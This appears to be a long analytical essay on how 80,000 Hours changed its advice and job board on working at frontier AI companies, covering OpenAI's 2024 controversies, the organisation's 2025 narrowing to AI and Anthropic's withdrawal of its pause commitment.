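80,000 Hours drew on surveys of people it considered experts. The first was about whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to capabilities work (work whose main effect is to make AI more powerful). One anonymous respondent noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a big machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more researcher would increase that number by about 0.017%, but the respondent thought that what this person learned could help safety far more than that. If 300 people worked on safety, for example, one more would be an increase of 0.33%, twenty times as large.

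The comparison makes capabilities jobs look better than they are because it counts every conference author equally. A researcher who helps OpenAI train its next model probably does much more to speed up AI than an average author. The benefit to safety also depends on the person eventually moving into safety work. 80,000 Hours wrote that it was wary of this kind of argument because people can use it to excuse unethical acts, but that there seemed to be something to it.

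Hilton stated the advice most strongly in February 2024, in a reply to a critic. He wrote that working in labs "can be the best career step for some of our readers", even in non-safety roles, and called this the core reason 80,000 Hours listed such roles on its job board.

### OpenAI's departures and secret agreements

In May 2023, a month before the review came out, that critic had emailed several staff members about jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic that the board listed under AI safety. The critic argued that OpenAI's rapid scaling had drawn Google and others into a race and that Anthropic seemed to be on the same path. The critic also complained that the board didn't warn applicants about this, and guessed that at least half of them didn't know the history. By the critic's account, staff removed one listing after the email and another after the public post in February 2024, and otherwise pointed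 to their existing articles.

In May 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team quit. They complained of a lack of support. The team was supposed to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power, which it reportedly never got. OpenAI dissolved the team after the departures.

The same month, the public learned that OpenAI had been pressuring departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements. Those who refused risked losing stock they had already earned, perhaps worth millions of dollars. The agreements barred signers from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. OpenAI dropped the practice after an outcry.

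These events undercut each of the main reasons for joining. Safety research requires computing power, and employees have little influence if managers ignore them. Even the career capital looked less valuable if people who left weren't free to discuss what they had learned.

The agreements also made the evidence available to career advisers less reliable. 80,000 Hours could read OpenAI's job descriptions and talk to its staff, but the people with the worst experiences had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. 80,000 Hours might therefore have judged OpenAI too favorably even if it had asked all the right people.

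About a month later, 80,000 Hours cut back its OpenAI job listings. It disclosed this only in July, after Raemon (Raymond Arnold) called for it to drop the company altogether.

### The July dispute

Raemon went public without first raising the matter privately, believing that private discussion of such things is "more paralyzing than helpful". The critic's emails suggest this belief was reasonable. Barnes, the job board's manager, replied within two hours.

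Barnes agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and no longer trusted it to put safety first. But Barnes argued that even a reckless company wants to keep its models from leaking, and that the world benefits if it succeeds. Barnes also thought safety researchers could do important work there, even if they lacked political power and had to "play second fiddle" to the people making models more powerful.

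Raemon accepted that the case for security jobs was reasonable and objected mostly to safety jobs. Someone might do good in one of them, Raemon argued, but would need unusual skill to keep a clear view of the danger while getting on with OpenAI's leaders. A job board can't select for that skill, and new recruits might come away with a distorted idea of what safety research is.

Raemon also considered how OpenAI could regain its good standing. Raemon would give little weight to an apology from Altman, and much more to his departure and to senior leaders admitting what had gone wrong, holding people to account and explaining what would make them change their plans. Because OpenAI had already broken commitments, Raemon wanted actions that an insincere company would be unwilling to take.

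### Does a listing endorse the employer?

Barnes said that the job board points people to jobs where they can work on a major problem or build career capital, and that it doesn't endorse organizations. Some of the jobs are at organizations whose mission Barnes disagrees with.

A few readers defended this, arguing that a harmful company can contain a useful job. One of them thought the board should list any job that might plausibly be among the best options for the right person. Others pointed out that text at the top of the board described its jobs as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems". They argued that people who trust 80,000 Hours would see OpenAI there and conclude, whatever the small print said, that it was a good place to work.

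A survey of how many visitors took a listing as a sort of endorsement could have settled much of this disagreement, but nobody in the thread had one. One critic would have been surprised by a figure below 10%, and would then have thought better of the board. The critics' guess seems more likely to be right, because most visitors skim and 80,000 Hours is known for telling people which careers do good. Barnes conceded that implied endorsement might be a problem.

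That critic proposed splitting the board in two. One part would list only jobs at organizations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse. The other would list any job that might do a lot of good, whoever the employer was, and would ideally have a different name and website. After a similar complaint in 2023, 80,000 Hours had planned a smaller step in this direction, which was to give its most recommended organizations a different look on the board.

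Another commenter thought that a split would treat readers as unsophisticated, and preferred a single list with much blunter descriptions. They drafted a label comparing a safety job at OpenAI to working at a tobacco company to make cigarettes less harmful. They also thought that 80,000 Hours was acting as a kind of rating agency and so had to be able to give bad ratings. Many people had trusted the effective altruism movement's good opinion of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and had suffered for it.

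The critic who proposed the split worried that telling people to treat OpenAI as an enemy would hurt applicants, because OpenAI might be suspicious of anyone 80,000 Hours sent. The other commenter thought 80,000 Hours should give its honest opinion and accept the consequences.

Splitting the job board seems better for people who only glance at it, since they would notice a separate section before they read a label. The main drawback is that 80,000 Hours would have to decide publicly whether Anthropic and Google DeepMind belonged in the trusted section.

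80,000 Hours chose to rewrite its labels. When Raemon posted, the label for OpenAI described it as a "leading" company and mentioned "news stories relating to their safety work", which readers could easily have taken as praise. Barnes admitted to writing the line in a hurry and then neglecting it. 80,000 Hours changed the label within days and again about a month later, when it added a link about OpenAI's treatment of its staff. One commenter thought it had linked to the wrong article. The article covered contract terms that stopped staff from talking to regulators, but the commenter would first warn a friend considering OpenAI about the threats to take back employees' stock.

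### How far can applicants trust a job title?

Raemon pointed to an OpenAI listing for an alignment researcher, whose duties included writing code for training models, running experiments and "Designing novel approaches for using LLMs [large language models] in alignment research". Raemon saw a 60% chance that this was really a capabilities job with a safety label, and asked how 80,000 Hours would notice if OpenAI began to call ordinary jobs "alignment".

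Barnes answered that 80,000 Hours already left out some of OpenAI's nominal safety jobs because it doubted they were about safety. It considered the whole team as well as the job title. Barnes was enthusiastic about the Alignment Science team and approved of the Preparedness team, which looks for catastrophic risks, but was less sure of the Safety Systems team, where safety work might blend into product work. Barnes did not expect the team descriptions to be "straightforward lies", and would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or adopted a goal less focused on safety.

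Raemon replied that a team could be sincere and still useless. Its members might be learning how to control much smarter systems, they might wrongly believe they were, or managers might simply like the publicity. These cases would look much the same from outside. Barnes's publication test could expose a team that did nothing, but would be much worse at identifying one that published good papers on the wrong problem.

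Companies can also change their plans. OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023 as an ambitious safety project, and the people who joined seem to have believed in it, but the team lasted less than a year. A researcher who joined that fall could have read an honest job description and still found that the job had lost its purpose by the following summer.

### Would somebody else take the job anyway?

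Several defenders of the listings argued that OpenAI would fill its jobs with or without 80,000 Hours, so it would be better for those jobs to go to people who cared about safety.

The replaceability argument depends on what would have happened if the person had not taken the job. If a new employee does 5% more than the next candidate would have done, the employee's real effect is only that 5%, plus whatever the next candidate does elsewhere. But anyone who argues that a capabilities researcher does little damage because of replaceability has to admit that a safety researcher may do little good for the same reason, unless the safety researcher would make very different choices from the next candidate.

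Raemon thought that a typical recruit would do slight harm. OpenAI is good at hiring competent people and steering them into capabilities work, Raemon argued, so an offer is a sign that someone would be a bit better at that work than the runner-up. 80,000 Hours used nearly the same reasoning in its revised review eight weeks later. It added that high pay and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, in which case an extra applicant increases the total work done. It also thought that people have a common-sense moral reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if somebody else would.

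Another commenter wondered whether anyone suited to these jobs needed the job board to find them. The commenter argued that OpenAI was the most famous AI company in the world, and that anyone who learned of its safety jobs from 80,000 Hours probably didn't know enough about the field to be much use there. The commenter thought the board was more likely to influence people who already knew of a job but were hesitating, by making OpenAI look respectable. Security was an exception, since a skilled security engineer might never have thought of applying to OpenAI.

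This seems to be the best argument against listing the safety jobs, because it holds even if the jobs are good. One defender of the board largely conceded it, replying that listing a job the right people already know about does little good but also little harm. Barnes has also written that applicants with great credentials often don't fit the jobs they apply for, many of which require a lot of background knowledge of AI safety or effective altruism. Some well-qualified people underestimate themselves, and a listing may encourage them to apply. But a coaching call might have worked better, because an adviser could find out whether the person was ready for OpenAI.

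### "It's complicated"

The revised review came out on 30 August 2024, and its new recommendation was "it's complicated". In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) explained that 80,000 Hours had decided in May to update the review because events since the original had made staff more concerned about these jobs, and because they wanted to explain why they still thought some people should take them.

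80,000 Hours told readers to avoid jobs in scaling up models, marketing, fundraising, sales and general operations unless they trusted a company enough "to feel awesome" about its being a force for good. It thought the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly helped the company succeed and brought powerful AI sooner. As a rule of thumb, it suggested that, while nobody knows how to make such AI safe, people avoid work that mainly speeds up its development.

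It allowed some exceptions. If researchers slow down while companies keep buying chips, a later breakthrough could run on many more computers and cause a more sudden jump in what AI can do. Safety researchers call this a hardware overhang. A company that was much more responsible than its rivals might also reduce the danger by staying ahead of them, though this exception depends on believing that such a company exists.

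80,000 Hours also became more specific about who should take these jobs. It looked for people who understood the risks well, resisted social pressure and could afford to quit. It advised them to keep friends outside the company, and warned that high pay makes some people stay longer than they think they should.

| | Early 2024 | After the summer of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security jobs | Recommended | Recommended, with stronger warnings about the employer |
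| Most other jobs | Possibly the best step for some readers | Avoid unless you trust the company a great deal |
| Career capital | A main reason to join | Still "among the best", despite the drawbacks |
| OpenAI listings | Included jobs less closely tied to safety | Security and direct safety only |
| Anthropic listings | On the board | Still on the board |

80,000 Hours was partly open about the change. Koehler named the earlier article and explained why 80,000 Hours had rewritten it, but didn't repeat what Hilton had said about non-safety jobs or say that it had been wrong. Barnes had described the old OpenAI listings as "more tangentially safety-related", and the critic who had emailed in 2023 responded by posting Hilton's statement from February, which defended jobs that had nothing to do with safety. Barnes was writing a quick forum comment and may not have had that statement in mind.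 Still, someone who had joined a product team in 2023 to build career capital would have had to compare the two reviews to learn that 80,000 Hours now advised against most such jobs.

### How readers took it

Readers responded more warmly to the changes than to the policy that remained. One called the August label "a great update", and a critic who had found the July version insufficient still thanked Barnes for it. Barnes in turn thanked Raemon for prompting the improvements, but suspected that they still disagreed about important things.

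Koehler's post announcing the new review received 57 points, and Raemon's complaint received 266. The difference may only reflect that more people enjoy reading an argument than a long career guide.

Some readers wanted a break with the whole industry. One argued that the movement had spent a decade trying and failing to influence AI companies from the inside, and should now make it embarrassing to work for them. A person who recruits for AI safety groups considered boycotting 80,000 Hours until it added warnings to its job board. The recruiter had thought OpenAI's entire safety team had quit, and still wanted the warnings after learning that this was wrong.

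The critic who had emailed in 2023 complained that 80,000 Hours acted only after OpenAI's superalignment team had collapsed, three years after the first group of safety researchers left the company. 80,000 Hours was also still listing 33 jobs at Anthropic, which the critic thought had been racing to build more powerful models for over a year.

The complaint about Anthropic is fair if the problem is speeding up AI, since Anthropic was doing that too. It is weaker if the problem is broken promises and secret agreements, because the evidence of these in 2024 was about OpenAI. Raemon also thought 80,000 Hours shouldn't advertise Anthropic jobs, but found the case less clear and guessed that a warning might be enough.

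Karnofsky's ties to both Anthropic and 80,000 Hours' largest funder make it harder to assess 80,000 Hours' judgement of Anthropic. 80,000 Hours discloses these ties in a footnote to the review, beside a link to one of his articles. The footnote isn't attached to the review's comparison of companies, which reports that AI Lab Watch, a site that scores companies' conduct on safety, ranked Anthropic first. Outsiders produced that score, but readers of the comparison would still want to know about the ties.

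### Events or critics?

Events seem to have changed the advice more than criticism did. The critic made much the same case in May 2023 and February 2024, and got one listing removed each time. Then the superalignment team broke up, and within about a month 80,000 Hours had cut back its OpenAI listings and decided to rewrite the review. Raemon's post can't have caused either decision, because it appeared afterward, on 3 July. Barnes mentioned the next day that the review was already being updated.

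Raemon deserves much of the credit for the new labels. The earlier critic may also have helped staff see more quickly what the news from OpenAI meant, though nothing staff have written shows this. Some of that news was itself criticism. Jan Leike, who helped lead the superalignment team, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on policy, both publicly explained why they had left the company. 80,000 Hours evidently found insiders who had given up their jobs more convincing than an outsider who had read the company's announcements.

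This way of weighing the evidence was sensible in 2024, but it meant waiting for a disaster at each company. 80,000 Hours would have asked in advance what would make it stop listing a company if it had followed the critics' approach, but Barnes gave tests like that only for teams.

### The advice after Jacob Coxon's resignation

The review changed little over the next two years. In early September 2026, 80,000 Hours still dated its last substantial update to August 2024. It had made smaller edits since then, such as adding OpenAI's 2025 legal fight over its nonprofit's control of the business. But it still listed the leading companies "as of summer 2024" and thought they might build highly powerful general AI "in the next few decades", even though it had by then reorganized its own work around the possibility that this would happen much sooner. It also still praised Anthropic's Responsible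 Scaling Policy for inspiring similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policy did inspire them, but the passage didn't mention that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause.

A week later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He gave up his equity to leave. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills in *Scoop* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

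80,000 Hours had told employees of AI companies that they could complain, blow the whistle or resign if they saw something really harmful, but that in many cases this probably wouldn't make a difference. Coxon's resignation did make a difference. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, helped along by the heads of AI companies who called for a slowdown. The resignation shows that a job at an AI company can give someone public credibility that an outside critic lacks, though they may have to leave to use it. It doesn't show that the next resignation will matter as much, and most people who quit never reach such an audience.

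80,000 Hours also warns that colleagues and money may gradually lead employees to take the risks less seriously. Hubinger's reply bears on this worry because he had kept his job and was still willing to agree with Coxon in public. OpenAI's staff saw a less encouraging example in October, when the company fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. The three dispute its account.

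80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have announced a change to its advice on these jobs after either event. In March its review still ended with a link to vacancies at frontier AI companies. Eight days after Coxon's post, 80,000 Hours updated its page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*. The page's menu of AI careers includes technical research, security, policy and advocacy but has no entry for frontier companies. The missing entry is weak evidence of a change, because people can do several of the listed jobs at Anthropic or OpenAI, and the menu may be older than the update.

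However, 80,000 Hours has been speaking more directly to people who already work at the companies. *What should you do next?*, its companion page to a video about OpenAI, tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". One of its three examples is a group of current OpenAI employees whose complaints about the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments. The other two, Jade Leung and Kokotajlo, are people who left. Leung became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded a forecasting group and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario. Their careers support the old argument about career capital better than the argument about influence from within.

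By late November, 80,000 Hours was also urging the general public to act. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) argued that ordinary people could together have an enormous effect by pressing their governments, probably larger than the AI companies' effect. He still thought it "fantastic" if someone could work on the problem full time, so this added to the career advice.

When 80,000 Hours launched its YouTube channel, AI in Context, a forum user complained that jobs at technology companies appeared at the very top of the job board in the week of the first video. The user wanted 80,000 Hours to flag these jobs or list them separately, much as the critic had proposed in 2024, and to make people go through the career review before seeing them. The user also thought that 80,000 Hours had given idealistic researchers "a green light to go for the companies", and that universities had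 lost people who might have become independent critics or government advisers.

### Joining Anthropic, or refusing to

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years, joined Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he would help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how the model should behave. He thought that AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He joined anyway because he thought he could do good there.

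In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a MIRI staff member takes a similar view of the danger but advises people against working at the labs. The staff member argues that no lab has described a workable way to align AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much, even one who resists the pressures of the job. If a company made an important alignment discovery, a binding agreement might prevent its researchers from sharing it. Building an aligned superintelligence would also take far more work than building one that merely functions, and the leading labs spend most of their resources on merely making it function. The essay calls all of this work irresponsible because nobody knows how powerful a model can get before it becomes catastrophic.

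The two mostly disagree about what one person can change. Carlsmith took an unusual job, in which a few people help decide how a widely used AI behaves. The MIRI essay is addressed to software engineers, whom a company could more easily replace. Both could be giving good advice to the people they have in mind. But they would still disagree about Carlsmith's job, because a better description of how a superintelligence should behave won't help much if Anthropic can't align one at all, while the people who write that description could matter a great deal if current methods might work.

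They would also disagree about how a respected person's arrival affects a company. Carlsmith can say openly that Anthropic has no adequate plan, but his decision to join may persuade others that it is a reasonable place to work, as critics feared a job board listing would. He showed his post to the communications teams at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic before publishing it, and wrote that he was speaking only for himself. His publishing such a bleak assessment is some evidence that Anthropic lets its staff speak frankly, at least when they are joining.

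80,000 Hours now includes Carlsmith's post on its list of recommended reading for people considering these jobs. The only other blog post on the list is "Ten people on the inside", and the MIRI essay isn't included.

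## Why did 80,000 Hours narrow its work to AI, and how did its audience react?

80,000 Hours has ranked the risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but it has gone back and forth on how much to say about them. In 2020, it listed among its mistakes giving its most engaged readers the impression that it cared about little besides AI. In 2025, it told readers that nearly everything new it published would have to help AI go well.

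### Too much AI, then too little

In *Our mistakes*, its public list of errors, 80,000 Hours admitted in 2020 that from about 2017 to 2019 it had seemed to focus on AI and neglect other threats to humanity's long-term future. In November 2019, a forum user described the organization as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety".

A few months later Brenton Mayer, a staff member, asked several committed effective altruists what they thought 80,000 Hours believed, and then asked his colleagues what they actually believed. The effective altruists overestimated how highly staff valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, by a factor of two to five. They also thought staff wanted about double the share of the movement to work on AI that staff actually did. The poll was small and informal, so the exact multiples don't mean much, but respondents clearly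 overestimated how strongly staff favored AI work.

80,000 Hours responded with longer lists of worthwhile problems and careers, and a podcast episode that aired doubts about the movement's focus on AI. It decided not to publish a blunt statement that most effective altruists shouldn't work on AI. It had once written something similar about earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate), and the message had spread in a much stronger form than intended.

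Even the gentler correction seems to have gone too far. In July 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note that its recent articles had probably understated how important it thought AI was. AI had topped its list throughout, so both admissions were about the impression 80,000 Hours had given.

### The bet of March 2025

Next, 80,000 Hours decided that its staff would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. The organization and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have guessed five years before. Governments hadn't yet settled the laws and norms that would govern it, so there was still time to influence them. 80,000 Hours also had too few writers to cover AI properly and keep researching everything else. Bowerman expected about 80% of podcast episodes to be about AI, up from about 40% over the previous two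 years.

One commenter objected to part of the evidence, an AGI forecast from the prediction site Metaculus. An AI could meet the forecast's definition of AGI by passing some tests and assembling a complicated model car, without being able to do anyone's job for a week. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was "a mediocre proxy" and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved.

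In its announcement, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might fail, but said little about how. Chana Messinger, a new staff member, wrote in the comments that the change could be a mistake if it put off part of the audience, if AI turned out to be less dangerous or other problems more important, or if it damaged the movement that had produced many of the people 80,000 Hours relied on. Arden Koehler, who ran the website, accepted that slow progress in AI would hurt the organization's reputation, though she thought it would be better for the world. Another commenter wondered why people always brought up the harm to reputation from being wrong and never the benefit of having been right.

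### Agreement about AI, regret about 80,000 Hours

The announcement got 228 points on the EA Forum. Many of the critics shared 80,000 Hours' view of AI but objected to losing a career adviser that served every cause. The two highest-scoring comments, with 185 and 158 points, both expressed regret. The first commenter was "pretty convinced" that the new direction was valuable, but wanted 80,000 Hours to pursue it under another name and keep at least a small version of the old service. The second worked on AI full-time and thought it was probably the most pressing problem, but didn't think a central organization should stake so much on one cause given so much uncertainty.

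Staff replied that starting a second organization would take time they didn't think they had, and that the existing website didn't convey how urgent they believed the situation was. Another commenter argued that the movement needed a career adviser for all causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate because of its experience and reputation. A different commenter pointed out that the movement also needed a good AI career adviser quickly, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate for that too. The choice then depends on which role someone else could fill sooner.

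Other groups filled part of the gap in general career advice, though not quickly. Two smaller career services, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, already existed. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum, said in March 2025 that it wanted career services for all causes to exist but wasn't yet the right organization to host them. In April 2026, it began adding full-time jobs from every cause to its own job board.

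The people who introduce students to effective altruism had a more immediate problem. An organizer at the University of Chicago had been sending students to 80,000 Hours for career advice at the end of an introductory course. The organizer was already uncomfortable with how much of that advice concerned AI, and now expected to stop referring students there. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the announcement was an improvement because students could now see where the advice was likely to lead. He seems right that this is more honest, but it doesn't help students who haven't chosen a cause and want advice that isn't committed to one.

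A French commenter explained why that might matter even to someone who cares only about AI. He had found effective altruism while looking for a worthwhile career, and thought he would have skipped a website about AI. He later came to see threats to humanity's survival as a top priority, gave most of his previous year's donations to AI work and managed the French translation of the 80,000 Hours career guide. His story can't show how common this path is, but 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, more than named anything else, according to a review that 80,000 Hours (2025) published in September. The survey came before the announcement, so it can't show whether the change has reduced that influence.

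Bowerman answered that the purpose of 80,000 Hours was to help solve the world's biggest problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. In 2019, though, the organization had listed paying too little attention to its effect on the movement's culture as a mistake. It thought this effect might matter more in the long run than the careers it changed. That year it also regretted not telling people sooner which services it wouldn't provide, since other groups might have stepped in. This time it named the subjects it was dropping and the organizations that covered some of them.

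Some of the hurt came from the wording. NickLaing, a frequent forum user, called the post tone-deaf because it was upbeat and hardly mentioned the people whose work it seemed to push aside. Koehler replied that she had checked the post mainly for clarity and wished she had done more to show that staff had weighed the costs. Bowerman apologized and thanked people working on global health and farm animals, which NickLaing said made a big difference. The exchange took about a day, and 80,000 Hours didn't have to change its plan.

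Supporters were mostly relieved. One had worried that the movement's bigger organizations would react too slowly to AI. Another thought that staff had wanted the shift for some time, and that it was better for 80,000 Hours to change than for its senior people to leave and start again elsewhere. Several praised the openness of the announcement, but a newcomer, in *80000 hours pivots to ai and how ea should handle community*, was wary of a "lack of transparency and input". Both reactions make sense, because 80,000 Hours explained its decision publicly, but only after its staff had made it.

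A few people thought the plan was too timid. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller saw no credible way for AGI to go well and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign for a shutdown. Koehler replied that she was much less pessimistic about AGI and more pessimistic about getting the whole world to stop.

One commenter suggested that 80,000 Hours promise to return to its broader work if AI investment or test results fell below a stated level by 2030. The announcement had mentioned plans to identify warning signs. But in its May 2026 strategy page, 80,000 Hours (2026) says only that it would change course if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem. Without a measurable criterion, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the strategy has failed.

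### The job board in July 2026

The job board remained broader than the rest of 80,000 Hours until July 2026, when Barnes dropped all but the junior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. According to the explanation on the 80,000 Hours site, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, had exceeded Barnes's forecast. The part of its bet about AI progress was therefore going well, but that doesn't settle whether 80,000 Hours needed to give up so much of its other work.

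80,000 Hours later extended its stated timeline for AGI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) said "AGI by 2030" until January 2026, when staff changed it to "within the next decade", according to a footnote on the page.

| Date | Stated expectation |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | AGI is plausible by 2030 |
| After January 2026 | AGI is plausible within a decade, and likelier in 2030–2035 than before 2030 |
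| May 2026 | AI will likely do most economically valuable mental work by 2040, and perhaps much sooner |
| July 2026 | Transformative AI is quite plausible within five years and quite likely by 2040 |

These statements use different definitions, and staff chose the 2040 date in May to be cautious, so that the page wouldn't go out of date. The statements don't contradict one another, but they don't show the expected dates moving steadily earlier either. Barnes seems to have relied more on the judgements that AI progress was now very unlikely to stall and that transformative AI probably wouldn't go well without a great deal more work. Whether progress stalls matters more to the argument than whether AGI comes in 2029 or 2033, because a stall would make a job fighting malaria relatively more valuable.

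Barnes kept listing junior jobs in the three fields because they build career capital. For example, charities that work on global health or animal welfare often teach people to estimate probabilities carefully, and Barnes hoped that recruits would later use such skills on AI. The charities presumably hope that their recruits will stay. Barnes acknowledged that the two sides valued these jobs differently, but thought the charities were still better off with the listings.

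Barnes responded to the objection that some people are better suited to other causes by saying that every field needs managers, strategists and communicators. This is a good answer for an operations manager but less convincing for someone who has spent fifteen years learning to run malaria programs, and experienced people were the ones who lost their listings.

Barnes wrote, "We could be wrong," and linked to three other job boards for people who disagreed. Barnes had also worked with those boards to make sure charities that 80,000 Hours dropped could still advertise somewhere.

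### Who is missing from the clicks?

Barnes expected to lose few users. Since the 2025 announcement, about 88% of the job board's users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, 8% only or mostly on other jobs, and 4% on a balance of the two.

These figures describe the people who were still using the board after 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AI. Suppose 1,000 people had used it before, 700 for AI jobs and 300 for other jobs, and four-fifths of the 300 then left. The remaining 60 would make up about 8% of users, the same share Barnes found. The true numbers may be very different, but the percentages don't rule this out. To check, 80,000 Hours would need to compare these percentages with the same figures from before the announcement.

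After the announcement, 80,000 Hours also changed its job board, displaying AI jobs more prominently and setting a higher bar for many others. Someone interested in both kinds of job could have ended up among the 88% because the other jobs were harder to find.

Some of the missing people may be using CEA's board. Hasselblad (2026), in *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*, reports that the board's monthly visitors grew from around 1,500 at the start of 2025 to around 7,900 by July 2026. When CEA surveyed visitors, 48% were not using other popular boards such as the one at 80,000 Hours. Many people were therefore looking for this kind of work in places where Barnes couldn't count their clicks. This isn't evidence that they left 80,000 Hours' board, since they may never have used it and CEA's board lists AI jobs too.

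Overall traffic is inconclusive evidence of how the audience reacted. By mid-2025, people had spent more than twice as many hours with 80,000 Hours' content as in all of 2024, mainly because of a very popular video about an AI scenario. Later that year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, website visits fell and the job board missed its target for clicks. Staff attributed the drop in visits to reduced marketing and the missed target to time spent on a new feature. Both explanations are plausible, but some visitors may also have left because they no longer thought the site was for them.

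### A list of mistakes, and what replaced it

80,000 Hours has been more willing than most organizations to publish evidence against itself. In *response to criticism* (2017), a critic of Ben Todd, who then ran 80,000 Hours, called its mistakes page an "unusual and especially praiseworthy sign of transparency". The critic also noted that Todd wanted other people's criticism to meet a high burden of proof, because false accusations had destroyed organizations.

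The page covers 2012 to early 2023, and its entries vary widely in importance. One concerns 70 unanswered emails. In another, 80,000 Hours regrets holding up Sam Bankman-Fried as a good example before FTX collapsed. A third describes advice that led someone to publish biology research they later feared might contribute to dangerous technology.

The entry on the organization's own impact may be the most useful to donors. 80,000 Hours measured its success by counting people who had changed their career plans because of it and scoring each change. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at its main funder, Open Philanthropy, contacted some of the people behind the highest scores and asked in detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave it much less credit than it had given itself. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the career changes it tracked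 by a factor of two.

80,000 Hours checked its records and found that five changes it had scored at 100 or more no longer met the standard. Each had counted for at least as much as a hundred changes with a score of 1, so a few generous judgements could greatly inflate the total. 80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found in 2019 and spent about a year of one person's time on better methods. It was unsure how large the correction should be.

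Finding this error meant interviewing people whose careers 80,000 Hours claimed to have changed. Cotra could do that as an analyst for a funder, but an ordinary reader could not. The mistakes page then made the result available to everyone else, including smaller donors without analysts.

A notice at the top now says that the page is not actively maintained and was last updated in early 2023, although the name of Cotra's employer has since been changed to Coefficient Giving. The notice also says that staff still reflect on their mistakes internally, and it refers readers to the organization's reviews.

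80,000 Hours published its next review in September 2025. It had considered skipping the review because it wasn't raising money, and settled on a "minimal" version without opinionated reflections. It warned that this version was "more positively framed than it otherwise would be", partly because problems are harder to write about clearly. The review does report that $4.8 million of advertising and sponsorship had cost more per promising user than staff would have liked, and that 80,000 Hours was cutting its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. But the section on the job board doesn't mention the decision to drop many OpenAI jobs in 2024.

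Since then, 80,000 Hours has switched to shorter updates every six months, according to its *Organisational reviews*. In the first, 80,000 Hours admits to missing a target and to a larger number of weak applicants from the job board. The updates are more frequent than the old reviews but mainly cover recent operations. 80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have repeated Mayer's 2020 poll since its turn to AI, so it is hard to know whether readers now understand its priorities any better.

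## What happened when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training and releasing more powerful AI models whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic had offered that promise to governments, other companies and the public as a reason to trust it, so its reversal differed from those of MIRI and 80,000 Hours, which had changed their minds about what works.

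### A safety organization that sells AI

Anthropic presents itself as a company that exists to make AI safer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a successful and careful company can lead the rest of the industry to be more careful too, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

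Critics think Anthropic uses the safety label mainly to attract investors, staff and political influence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with some bold and costly decisions but finds others deeply disappointing. He thinks Anthropic can be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough.

The case belongs with the others whichever view is right, because people relied on Anthropic's safety label. According to Amodei, many of his staff chose Anthropic over other employers because of practices like these. If the critics are right, those employees had even more reason to want the promises in writing.

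### The promise of 2023

The original Responsible Scaling Policy was a set of if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The rules covered only catastrophes that an AI model directly caused, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly blank, since nobody knew what much stronger models would require. In its 2023 announcement, it committed to defining level 4 before reaching level 3, and warned that the measures might require solving open research problems.

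Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that this was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. In May 2025, Anthropic still opened version 2.2 by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

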